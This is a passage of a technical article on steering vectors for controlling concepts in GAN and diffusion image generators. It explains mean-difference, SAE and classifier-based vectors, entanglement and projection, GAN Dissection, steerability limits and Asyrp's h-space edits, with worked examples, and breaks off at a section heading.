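# Steering vectors for controlling concepts in image generators

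## How an image generator works and what steering changes in it

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, usually together with a written prompt, into a picture. A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to the network's internal state while it runs, so that a chosen concept (a smile, a hat, a painter's style) appears, grows stronger or disappears. The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. Researchers have steered two main families of generator: generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models.

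### Generators that work in one pass

A GAN trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, against each other. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. The generator $G$ takes a random latent vector $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image, either real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to bring $D(G(z))$ near 0 and the generator to bring it near 1. In the ideal end state, generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image.

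After training, the generator is used alone and turns a latent vector $z$ into an image in a single pass. The basic design takes no prompt, so getting a different image requires changing $z$ or the activations computed from it.

### Generators that remove noise

Diffusion models, which Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, describes as the driving force behind today's best generators, build a picture gradually. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a training image $x_0$ and mixed it with random noise $\epsilon$:

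$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1.$$

Over 1,000 levels $t$, the image's share $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new image, Ho and colleagues started from pure noise and ran the network once per level, each time subtracting part of the predicted noise and adding a little fresh noise. Each pass is called a denoising step, and every step uses the same weights.

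Current models need far fewer steps. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) ran the 12-billion-parameter model Flux.1 [dev] in 28 steps and its faster version, Flux.1 [schnell], in 4. Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also predict a velocity (the direction in which the noisy picture should move) instead of predicting noise as older models do, but the loop is otherwise much the same.

Running this loop on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it, and ran the diffusion model on the compressed version. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) used an autoencoder that compresses a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, arranged in a 32 × 32 grid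 with four numbers per cell.

The denoising network of Rombach and colleagues was a U-Net, a convolutional network that reduces its input to a coarse grid and enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention, the layers through which image positions read information from the text:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each image position has a query (a row of $Q$), and each token of the prompt, roughly a word, has a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). For each position, the layer compares the query with every key, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "a cat in a hat", positions at the top of the cat's head might put most of their weight on "hat". The layer's output at each position is what the text contributes there, which makes it a natural place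 to intervene.

Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the 32 × 32 grid into 256 patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, where attention lets the patches exchange information. It took class labels as input instead of text prompts. Text-to-image successors such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 process image patches and prompt tokens in two parallel streams, and joint attention lets every token attend to both streams. These models have no separate cross-attention layer, so steering methods built for that layer cannot be applied to them directly.

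One further mechanism affects every attempt at steering. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) drops the condition at random during training, so that one network learns to denoise with a prompt and without. At each denoising step the sampler then obtains both predictions and combines them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the prediction with an empty one, and $w$ the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ the formula returns the prompted prediction; larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, point out that guidance multiplies a change in the prompted prediction by $w$ and a change in the unprompted one by $1-w$. At $w = 5$ the factors are 5 and −4. A steering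 vector that shifts both predictions equally ends up with a factor of only 1, while the same vector in the prompted pass alone gets 5. Meral and colleagues keep a separate vector for each pass, and *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) steers the prompted pass only.

### The addition itself

An activation is the vector of numbers a network holds at one layer and position while it processes an input. In the largest model of Peebles and Xie an activation has 1,152 numbers. The model has 28 blocks and 256 image positions, so with 250 denoising steps a single picture involves about 1.8 million activations, counting block outputs alone. Steering changes some of them by addition:

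$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. Suppose the activation has only three numbers, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and let $v = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The network then continues from $(2, 0.2, 2.1)$ if $\alpha = 2$, and from $(2, -2.2, -1.1)$ if $\alpha = -2$. The first number stays the same because $v$ is zero there. The component of the activation along $v$, which is the dot product of the two, changes from −0.2 to 1.8 when $\alpha = 2$ and to −2.2 when $\alpha = -2$.

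If $v$ represents a concept, a positive $\alpha$ amplifies that concept in the picture and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses it. *EquiSteer* (2026) states this rule for vectors at cross-attention outputs. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, a vector for "old" makes people look progressively older as $\alpha$ increases from zero.

If $\alpha$ is too large, though, the picture may break down. At $\alpha = 20$, the toy activation becomes $(2, 11, 16.5)$, nearly nine times its original length. This activation is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike those the model produces in normal use, and the later layers were not trained to handle it.

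The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. This holds well enough to be useful for many concepts, but *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows a case where steering along a direction gives poor control. In a strength sweep, which generates the same image at several steering strengths, the original attribute persisted for a while and then jumped to the target, whereas images made from prompts passed smoothly through the intermediate stages.

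Anyone who steers a diffusion model has to settle the layer, the denoising steps, the positions, the vector and the strength. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, use an update rule that shows most of these choices at once:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,u.$$

The indices $t$ and $p$ stand for the denoising step and the image position. The mask $M_p$ is 1 inside the object being changed, such as a dress, and 0 elsewhere. The vector $u$ has length 1, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$, so $\rho = 0.15$ means the added vector is 15% as long as a typical activation. In the basic formula, $\alpha$ equals $\rho R(t)$. Increasing $\rho$ does not always help. For one vector that Xu and colleagues tried on a dress, doubling $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought the dress no closer to the request and nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

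The choice of which steps to steer matters because early denoising steps set a picture's layout and late ones refine its detail, so the same vector can have different effects at different steps. Practice varies widely among three systems from 2026.

| | Konovalova and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Meral and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Outputs of selected blocks | Output of one block | Outputs of all blocks |
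| Denoising steps | All, with one vector from the first step | All, with one vector | All, with one vector for the early half and one for the late half |
| Positions | Prompt tokens | Image positions inside a mask | Every token of a stream |
| Vector | Difference of averages | SAE decoder direction | Fitted to imitate a retrained model |
| Strength | Varies with the prompt and the current activation | Swept over several values | Fixed at 1 |

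### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to take the average activation with a concept present and subtract the average activation with it absent. The result is called the mean-difference vector. Suppose two pictures with hats give the activations $(2, 1, 4)$ and $(0, 3, 4)$, and the same two scenes without hats give $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 3, 1)$. The averages are $(1, 2, 4)$ and $(1, 2, 1)$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels everything the two groups share and leaves $(0, 0, 3)$.

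Konovalova and colleagues build such groups from pairs of prompts like "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", starting both prompts in a pair from the same random seed so that chance differences cancel too. They use 20 pairs for a concrete object and 135 for nudity. The method's weakness is that if every prompt with a hat also happened to produce a sunny street, the vector would include the street as well.

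A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Xu and colleagues write the SAEs they train on diffusion transformers as

$$z = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ (rescaled in some variants) and returns $z$, a list with one value for each feature, or dictionary entry. The function $\phi$ sets most of these values to zero; in one common design it keeps only the $k$ largest. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_m d_m$, where the decoder directions $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_m$ are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$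 are learned offsets. Training makes $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$ while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero.

We use this network's encoder to read a feature and its decoder to inject one. Suppose two features have the overlapping decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. An activation that contains two units of the first and one of the second is $2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6, 0.8, 0)$. Its dot product with $d_1$ is 2.6 instead of 2, because the second feature contributes 0.6. The encoder can correct for this with a separate row of weights, $w_1 = (1, -0.75, 0)$, whose dot product with the activation is 2.

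The −0.75 in $w_1$ cancels the second feature. It is not part of what the first feature contributes to an activation, so injecting $w_1$ would needlessly lower the second number. Raising $z_1$ by $\alpha$ and leaving the other values alone changes the rebuilt activation by exactly $\alpha d_1$, so researchers commonly use the decoder direction, $d_1$, as the steering vector.

For each feature, Xu and colleagues collect the 64 image patches with the highest values of $z_i$, each from a different picture. They compare these patches with a request such as "red dress" to find the feature that fits best, then add that feature's $d_i$ in the dress region of the image.

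*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* instead trains a linear classifier on activations and uses its weights as the steering vector, and Meral and colleagues find theirs by optimisation.

### How steering differs from prompting, fine-tuning and LoRA

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods of adapting a language model by what they change. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations while the model runs. The classification fits image generators equally well.

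Rewriting "a dress" as "a red dress" is easy, but it changes the text input to every image position, so the pose or the background may change too. A prompt also has no adjustable setting comparable to $\alpha$. Fine-tuning continues training the network on new examples or a new objective. Its effects persist for every later picture and are hard to undo, whereas a user can remove a steering vector between pictures.

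Low-rank adaptation reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them, which cuts the number of trainable parameters in the language model GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. Steering also leaves the original weights unchanged, but Meral and colleagues show that an adapter's effect varies with the input. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ (here the input of a layer, no longer the SAE's list) by a matrix $W$, an adapter $\Delta W$ turns the result into $Wz + \Delta W z$. For the smallest possible adapter, $\Delta W = b a^{\top}$, the added term is $(a^{\top} z)\,b$, which is a steering vector $b$ whose strength the network recomputes for each token. In plain steering, neither the vector nor its strength depends on the input, although some systems, like that of Konovalova and colleagues, add an adjustable strength.

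Meral and colleagues took image models that others had tuned by reinforcement learning to score higher on legible lettering, correct composition or human preference. They froze the untuned originals and fitted constant vectors, which do not depend on the prompt, to make the originals' predictions match those of the tuned models. On six image models, the vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the gain in score. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors comprise 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the adapter whose effect they approximate. The same vector can have different effects on different prompts because attention and the later layers mix it with activations that do depend on the prompt.

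Adding a constant vector can change an image a great deal when the vector has been fitted to produce the desired output. Mean-difference vectors and SAE features come instead from patterns in activations, and neither method involves checking how the vector changes the image.

Feature validity is how well a feature's activation tracks the concept that its label names. Steering success is how reliably adding a vector to the model's activations makes the target concept appear, at a stated level of side effects. Side effects are any unrequested changes to the image, from a blurred face to a different background. Xu and colleagues score the change inside the target region separately from the preservation of everything outside it. They also warn that interpreting a feature does not establish that it can control generation.

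## 2015–2021: concept directions in generative adversarial networks

### Arithmetic on faces

The idea that a concept is a direction came to image generators from research on words. Language researchers had found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands closest to the vector for "queen". Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried similar sums on the latent vectors of a GAN trained on about 350,000 faces. A sum for a smiling man, for instance, is

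$$z_{\text{new}} = \bar z_{\text{smiling woman}} - \bar z_{\text{neutral woman}} + \bar z_{\text{neutral man}},$$

where each bar denotes an average over a few examples. With one example per concept the results were unstable, but with three they were consistent. This makes sense, because a single latent vector also fixes the hair, the pose and the lighting, and averaging dilutes these. The same sums on raw pixels gave only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces. Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from faces looking left and faces looking right, and it reliably rotated other faces.

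In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed a smile vector from labelled photographs. White used models with an encoder, a network that converts a photograph into a latent vector. The smile vector was the average latent vector of smiling faces minus that of unsmiling ones, which is the simplest form of mean-difference vector. White then ran an online service that added and removed smiles, and noticed that removing a smile also made faces look more male.

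The cause was the photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, 17% of the pictures show smiling men, 25% unsmiling men, 31% smiling women and 27% unsmiling women. Men therefore make up 17/48 of the smiling group and 25/52 of the unsmiling one. If a smile contributes a vector $s$ to the latent vector and being male contributes $m$, the difference of averages is

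$$s + \left(\tfrac{17}{48} - \tfrac{25}{52}\right) m \approx s - 0.13\,m.$$

Subtracting this vector removes the smile and adds a little of $m$. White corrected this by repeating some of the photographs until the groups were balanced, which makes the bracket zero. The same correction separated smiling from having an open mouth. The problem is worse in that case, since the same calculation with White's figures implies that the uncorrected smile vector contains about half an open-mouth vector.

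Balancing needs a label for the unwanted attribute. White's vector for removing blur also brightened pictures, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call dark pictures blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White instead blurred a set of photographs with a filter and subtracted the average latent vector of the originals from that of the blurred copies. The two sets differed only in blur, and the brightening disappeared.

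White also used these vectors as classifiers, by taking the dot product of a face's latent vector with the attribute vector. Average accuracy across the 40 attributes was 86% for one model and 84% for a GAN, close to the 87% of the best purpose-built classifier in the comparison. White proposed using this accuracy to compare attribute vectors, which assumes that a vector that classifies a concept well also controls it well. White's own results give some reason to doubt this assumption, because the GAN's smile vector is shown changing smiles but classified only 68% of faces correctly, compared with about 52% for always answering "not smiling".

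### InterFaceGAN: a boundary and its normal

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, replaced the difference of averages with a fitted boundary. Their method, InterFaceGAN, works as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent vectors, and score each face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses with a separate network.
2. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The scoring network is unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age.
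3. Fit a linear classifier to the latent vectors of 70% of these faces. It finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups.
4. Take the vector $n$ of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary (its normal), and generate a new face from $z + \alpha n$.

Shen and colleagues tested the boundaries on Progressive GAN, a generator of high-resolution faces, and report these accuracies in per cent:

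| Test faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| 480,000 random faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The clear cases make the method look better than it is because they exclude every face that is hard to classify. Still, moving along the normal changed all five attributes in both directions. The changes were gradual even though the classifier was trained only on yes-or-no labels.

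Concept directions also worked only over a limited range. A random latent vector has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from a given boundary, and when Shen and colleagues moved faces beyond that distance, the faces no longer looked like the same person. White had described a related problem. In a 100-dimensional latent space with the usual normal distribution, nearly all random vectors have a length close to 10, but the midpoint of a straight line between two of them has a length of about 7. Vectors that short very rarely occur in the generator's training.

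Ageing a face in Progressive GAN also tended to make it male. The normals for age and gender have a dot product of 0.49, so a step of $\alpha$ along the age normal $n_1$ is also a step of $0.49\alpha$ along the gender normal $n_2$. Shen and colleagues remove that part by projection:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^{\top} n_2)\,n_2.$$

The dot product of $n_1'$ with $n_2$ is $0.49 - 0.49 = 0$, so moving along $n_1'$ does not change the gender coordinate. However, a step along $n_1'$ moves the face only $1 - 0.49^2 \approx 0.76$ as far along the age normal, so the user needs a larger $\alpha$. When more than one attribute must stay fixed, the method subtracts the projection onto the span of their normals. Shen and colleagues used this to add glasses without changing age or gender.

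The dot products roughly match how often attributes occur together in the generated faces. For gender and glasses, the dot product is 0.52 and the correlation between the scores is 0.47. For age and glasses, they are 0.38 and 0.35. Shen and colleagues trace this partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

Another generator, StyleGAN, first converts $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$ and feeds $w$ to its layers. Attributes are generally less mixed in $w$, but moving along the age direction there could still add glasses. Projection separated age from glasses in $z$ but failed in $w$, where the two normals were already almost perpendicular and it subtracted almost nothing. When normals are almost perpendicular, a step along one barely changes the other classifier's score, yet glasses could still appear in the image. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020),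 in *InterFaceGAN*, add that projection cannot separate two attributes that share the same subspace. In the extreme case $n_1 = n_2$, the formula returns zero. They expect this to be rare in a space with many dimensions.

### GANSpace and StyleSpace: fewer labels, smaller controls

InterFaceGAN can only find directions for attributes that somebody has a classifier for. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for directions without naming a concept first. They sampled many vectors $w$ from StyleGAN and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the samples vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A person then moves a vector along each component and names what changes in the image.

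In all the models Härkönen and colleagues explored, large changes of viewpoint and layout occurred only in roughly the first 20 components. When they fixed a generated cat's coordinates along the first 8 components and randomised the other 504, its pose stayed the same but its appearance changed. Fixing 8 random directions instead preserved almost nothing.

Many components mixed concepts, though. One changed both head rotation and gender, but changed gender less when Härkönen and colleagues applied it only to the first three layers. Limiting the layers did not separate some other concepts. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Even within one model, the same vector could work on some pictures and fail on others. The wrinkle direction aged adults but had little effect on children, and the lipstick direction had little effect on men.

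Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, changed one number at a time. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and StyleGAN2 uses $w$ to compute one number per channel, which scales that channel's influence. A generator of 1024 × 1024 faces has 6,048 such numbers, not counting those that only affect colour conversion. Wu and colleagues scored how close each number in a space comes to representing a single attribute, with 1 as the maximum. The score was 0.31 for $z$, 0.54 for $w$ and 0.75 for the channel numbers.

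To find the channel for grey hair, Wu and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each channel's value in grey-haired examples lies from its average over all faces. They then divided the mean of these distances by their spread across the examples. A channel with a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.5 scores 6, while one with the same mean and a spread of 3 scores 1. They ranked the channels for 26 attributes and checked the top 30 for each by hand. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute cleanly on its own, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel worked. The method typically needs 10 to 30 positive examples, whereas InterFaceGAN uses 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative ones.

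The ten failures included "young", "big lips" and "high cheekbones", which occur together with other attributes in the training photographs. No single channel made a face young, although separate channels controlled wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. Two other failures, arched and bushy eyebrows, occurred because a ranking based on what the examples had in common missed the channels that controlled them. Wu and colleagues found those channels with a second method, which computes how strongly each channel affects each part of the image.

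To compare side effects fairly, Wu and colleagues adjusted each method until the classifier score for the target attribute had changed by the same amount, and then measured how much the scores for other attributes had changed. They call this measure Attribute Dependency. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing single channels changed the other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did at every strength tested. The classifiers are imperfect, however, because they were trained on photographs with the same correlations. The lipstick classifier, for example, could fail to detect lipstick on a man. Wu and colleagues therefore used changes in the classifiers' scores instead of their yes-or-no outputs.

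Finer control also made it easier to push the generator outside its normal range of inputs. Wu and colleagues tested this by searching for the values that best reproduced a real photograph. Searching over the channel numbers gave the most accurate copy but the worst artefacts after editing, while searching over $w$ gave the most natural edits but the least accurate copy.

### GAN Dissection: which units cause an object?

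Directions found from labels or statistics correlate with a concept, but the generator may not use them to draw it. In an early test of this, Radford and colleagues marked windows in generated bedrooms, trained a classifier to detect them from the generator's activations, and removed the 200 channels to which the classifier gave positive weights. The generator then mostly stopped drawing windows, sometimes replacing them with doors or mirrors, but image quality dropped.

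Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, turned this into a systematic method. They studied Progressive GANs trained on scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms, and called each channel a unit. The first stage matches units to objects. A segmentation network labels every pixel of a generated image with an object class. The unit's grid, enlarged to the size of the image, gives a mask of the places where the activation exceeds a threshold. Over many images, Bau and colleagues compute

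$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\text{area where the mask of unit } u \text{ and class } c \text{ overlap}}{\text{area that at least one of them covers}}.$$

If the mask covers 40 pixels, the trees cover 50, and 30 pixels belong to both, the score is 30/60 = 0.5. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of many colours and shapes, seen from many viewpoints.

In the second stage they intervene. Let $U$ be a set of units. Setting them to zero gives the image $x_a$, and setting them to a high constant gives $x_i$. The constant is each unit's average activation where the object is present. With $s_c(x)$ as the presence of class $c$ at the chosen places in image $x$, the average causal effect is

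$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)].$$

Objects tend to depend on several units, and 512 units form far too many sets of 20 to test them all. Bau and colleagues therefore gave every unit a degree of intervention between 0 and 1. They optimised all the degrees together for a large causal effect, with a penalty on the size of the degrees, and kept the 20 units with the highest degrees.

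Removing 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, but tables and chairs only shrank or thinned out. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms, though. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training picture of the scene contains it, because the generator has not learned an alternative.

The method could also improve images. Removing 20 units that people had linked to visible defects lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

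Whether an object could be inserted depended on its surroundings. Bau and colleagues set the same 20 door units to the same values at single positions in church scenes. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, orientation and style fitted the wall. It worked best where there was already a window or brickwork. It produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

Bau and colleagues then traced the inserted signal through the later layers. The change increased up to layer 12, and it affected the last layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers combine the door units with surrounding activations, so the same door values can produce different results. The trace shows where the outcomes diverge, but they left open how the generator suppresses the door. Later work on diffusion models also found that whether an injected concept appears depends on context.

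In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues chose units by overlap alone, which directly tested whether units that detect a concept well also control it well. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images and revealed the buildings behind the trees. Inserting the 20 best door units at every position in 10,000 images confirmed that doors are easy to add to buildings and almost impossible to add to the sky.

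The follow-up also found that a unit can predict fairly well whether an object will appear without being necessary for drawing it. In a generator of kitchen images, one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive, presumably by using other units.

### Steerability and the variety of the training data

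Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, asked how far a direction can take an image. By steerability they mean the degree to which moving through latent space can produce a basic visual change, such as zooming, shifting, rotating or recolouring. Instead of looking for a direction in labelled examples, they fitted one to its effect:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z+\alpha w),\ \mathrm{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\big)\big].$$

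Here $w$ is the direction being learned, not StyleGAN's intermediate vector. The function $\mathrm{edit}$ applies the change to the finished picture, for instance by cropping and enlarging it, to produce a target. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between that target and what the generator produces after a step of $\alpha$ along $w$. The procedure needs no labels.

On BigGAN, a generator for 1,000 classes of object, the learned directions worked only within limits. A Persian cat grew as the zoom increased, but only up to a certain size, and pizzas did not rotate. With larger steps, images either stopped changing or became unrealistic, and FID rose sharply for vertical shifts beyond 150 pixels. A badly chosen vector is an unlikely explanation for these limits, because Jahanian and colleagues had optimised the direction for its effect on the image. They also tried curved paths,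 in which the direction depends on the current position, and got similar results.

They attribute the limits of steering to a lack of variety in the training pictures. One direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines, which are nearly always red in photographs. To test this explanation, they sampled 100 classes and compared the spread of each property in the training data with how far steering could move it. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, 0.39 for vertical shift and 0.28 for horizontal shift. Steering could change the size of laptops, which are photographed at many sizes, much more than the size of robins.

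These correlations are clearly above zero but moderate. Squaring them shows that variety accounts for about a third of the differences in brightness between classes and under a tenth of those in horizontal shift. One exception is that StyleGAN could produce green faces although its training data contains none.

Jahanian and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the training data. They trained a small GAN on handwritten digits, with and without added copies that they had shifted, zoomed or rotated. With the copies, digits could be steered further before losing their structure, and training the generator and the direction together reduced the error further. But none of these approaches produced realistic changes in small colour photographs.

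### Control and entanglement by 2021

Work on GANs showed that a fixed vector can change a recognisable attribute in many pictures without retraining. The removal and insertion experiments also showed that some internal units help produce the objects they match. Most of this evidence comes from generators that make only one kind of picture, such as faces or churches, and much of it relies on visual inspection or biased classifiers.

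The remedy for entangled attributes depends on where the entanglement arises. If it comes from the examples used to compute a vector, as with White's smile vector, balancing the examples can remove it. If two directions overlap, projection can separate them. Projection does not help when the two normals are already nearly perpendicular but moving along one still changes the other concept, as with age and glasses in StyleGAN's $w$. This kind of entanglement shows up only in the generated images.

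## 2022–2024: finding concept directions inside diffusion models

A GAN computes each picture from one short latent vector, so researchers had an obvious place to look for concept directions. Diffusion models have no equivalent vector. A diffusion model that works on pixels starts from noise $x_T$ with as many numbers as the finished picture, and its network computes new activations at every denoising step. *NoiseCLR* (2023) describes finding directions as fairly straightforward in GANs and harder in diffusion models.

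In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) note that adjusting the initial noise $x_T$ to fit a text description gives distorted pictures or the wrong edit. They looked for concept directions inside the denoising network instead.

### The asymmetric reverse process

Kwon and colleagues used DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps. It can also run backwards, which recovers the starting noise of a real photograph almost exactly. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are again the shares of image and noise in $x_t$, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, one DDIM step is

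$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,P_t(\hat\epsilon) + D_t(\hat\epsilon), \qquad P_t(\hat\epsilon) = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{a_t}, \qquad D_t(\hat\epsilon) = b_{t-1}\,\hat\epsilon.$$

$P_t$ is the current estimate of the finished picture, and $D_t$ puts back the right amount of noise for the next step. Now suppose an edit shifts the predicted noise by $\Delta\epsilon$. The shift enters $P_t$ with a minus sign and $D_t$ with a plus sign, so $x_{t-1}$ changes by

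$$\left(b_{t-1} - \frac{a_{t-1}\,b_t}{a_t}\right)\Delta\epsilon.$$

Take $a_t = 0.6$ and $b_t = 0.8$, and let the next step have $a_{t-1} = 0.602$ and $b_{t-1} = 0.7985$. $P_t$ contributes $-0.8027\,\Delta\epsilon$ and $D_t$ contributes $+0.7985\,\Delta\epsilon$, which leaves only $-0.0042\,\Delta\epsilon$. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the shifted prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ in $P_t$ and keep the original one in $D_t$:

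$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,P_t(\tilde\epsilon) + D_t(\hat\epsilon).$$

This is the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. In the example it makes the effect of the shift nearly 200 times larger.

The cancellation holds for one small step, but it doesn't rule out ordinary symmetric edits. A larger step, from $a_t = 0.6$ to $a_{t-1} = 0.65$, leaves $-0.107\,\Delta\epsilon$, and small shifts in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps. Classifier-free guidance also shifts the prediction in both terms, and it changes pictures a great deal. Kwon and colleagues saw almost no change in the picture when they added random noise to both terms, but random noise need not accumulate as a consistent shift does. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues later steered both terms successfully in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023). They found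 that Asyrp amplifies an edit but requires running the network twice per step.

### h-space

Asyrp alone did not produce reusable directions. Kwon and colleagues fitted a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to make one face smile, but the same shift distorted other faces. They then moved the edit to the U-Net's innermost layer, where the grid is smallest, and called the space of its activations h-space. In a generator of 256 × 256 faces, this layer has 8 × 8 positions with 512 numbers each. The asymmetric process stays the same, except that $\tilde\epsilon$ is now the network's prediction after $\Delta h_t$ is added to its innermost activations.

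Kwon and colleagues found $\Delta h_t$ using CLIP, a network that converts images and texts into comparable vectors. Training rewarded edits that moved the image's CLIP vector in the same direction as the change from the vector for "face" to the vector for "smiling face", and penalised differences from the original picture. They usually trained a small network to output $\Delta h_t$ from the current activation and step, rather than optimising a separate vector for each step. Training took about 20 minutes per attribute on three graphics cards. They edited only the early steps, roughly the first half for a smile.

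In its usual form, then, the method adds a different vector for every picture and step. Whether one fixed vector would do was a separate question, which they examined in several ways:

- **Across images.** A $\Delta h_t$ optimised on one face made other faces smile too. Averaging the vectors from 20 images gave almost the same edits as computing one for each image.
- **Across steps.** Averaging over the steps as well, which leaves a single vector, still gave similar results, with occasional small differences in details such as hair. The differences were larger for styles absent from the training data, such as Pixar characters.
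- **Linearity.** Scaling the smile vector scaled the smile. Negative scales, which training had never included, reduced it. Adding the vectors for "young" and "sad" produced both changes.
- **Random vectors.** A random vector as long as the smile vector changed the picture slightly and left it realistic. The same test on the predicted noise distorted the picture badly.

The evidence for all four is a set of example pictures, which show that each can happen but not how often. Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to choose between edits made with Asyrp and with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model. They preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of choices for ordinary face attributes and 63.1% for unfamiliar styles. Asyrp also had the higher CLIP score for smiles (0.921 against 0.813), though its training optimised that same quantity. DiffusionCLIP preserved the layout of the face slightly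 better.

Edits in the first six layers had hardly any visible effect, and edits well past the innermost layer caused severe artefacts. Even in h-space, Asyrp rarely changed the overall style or objects at the edge of the picture. Finding a direction was harder in a model trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, because a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different activations. Kwon and colleagues had to collect similar images first.

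### Directions without a text description

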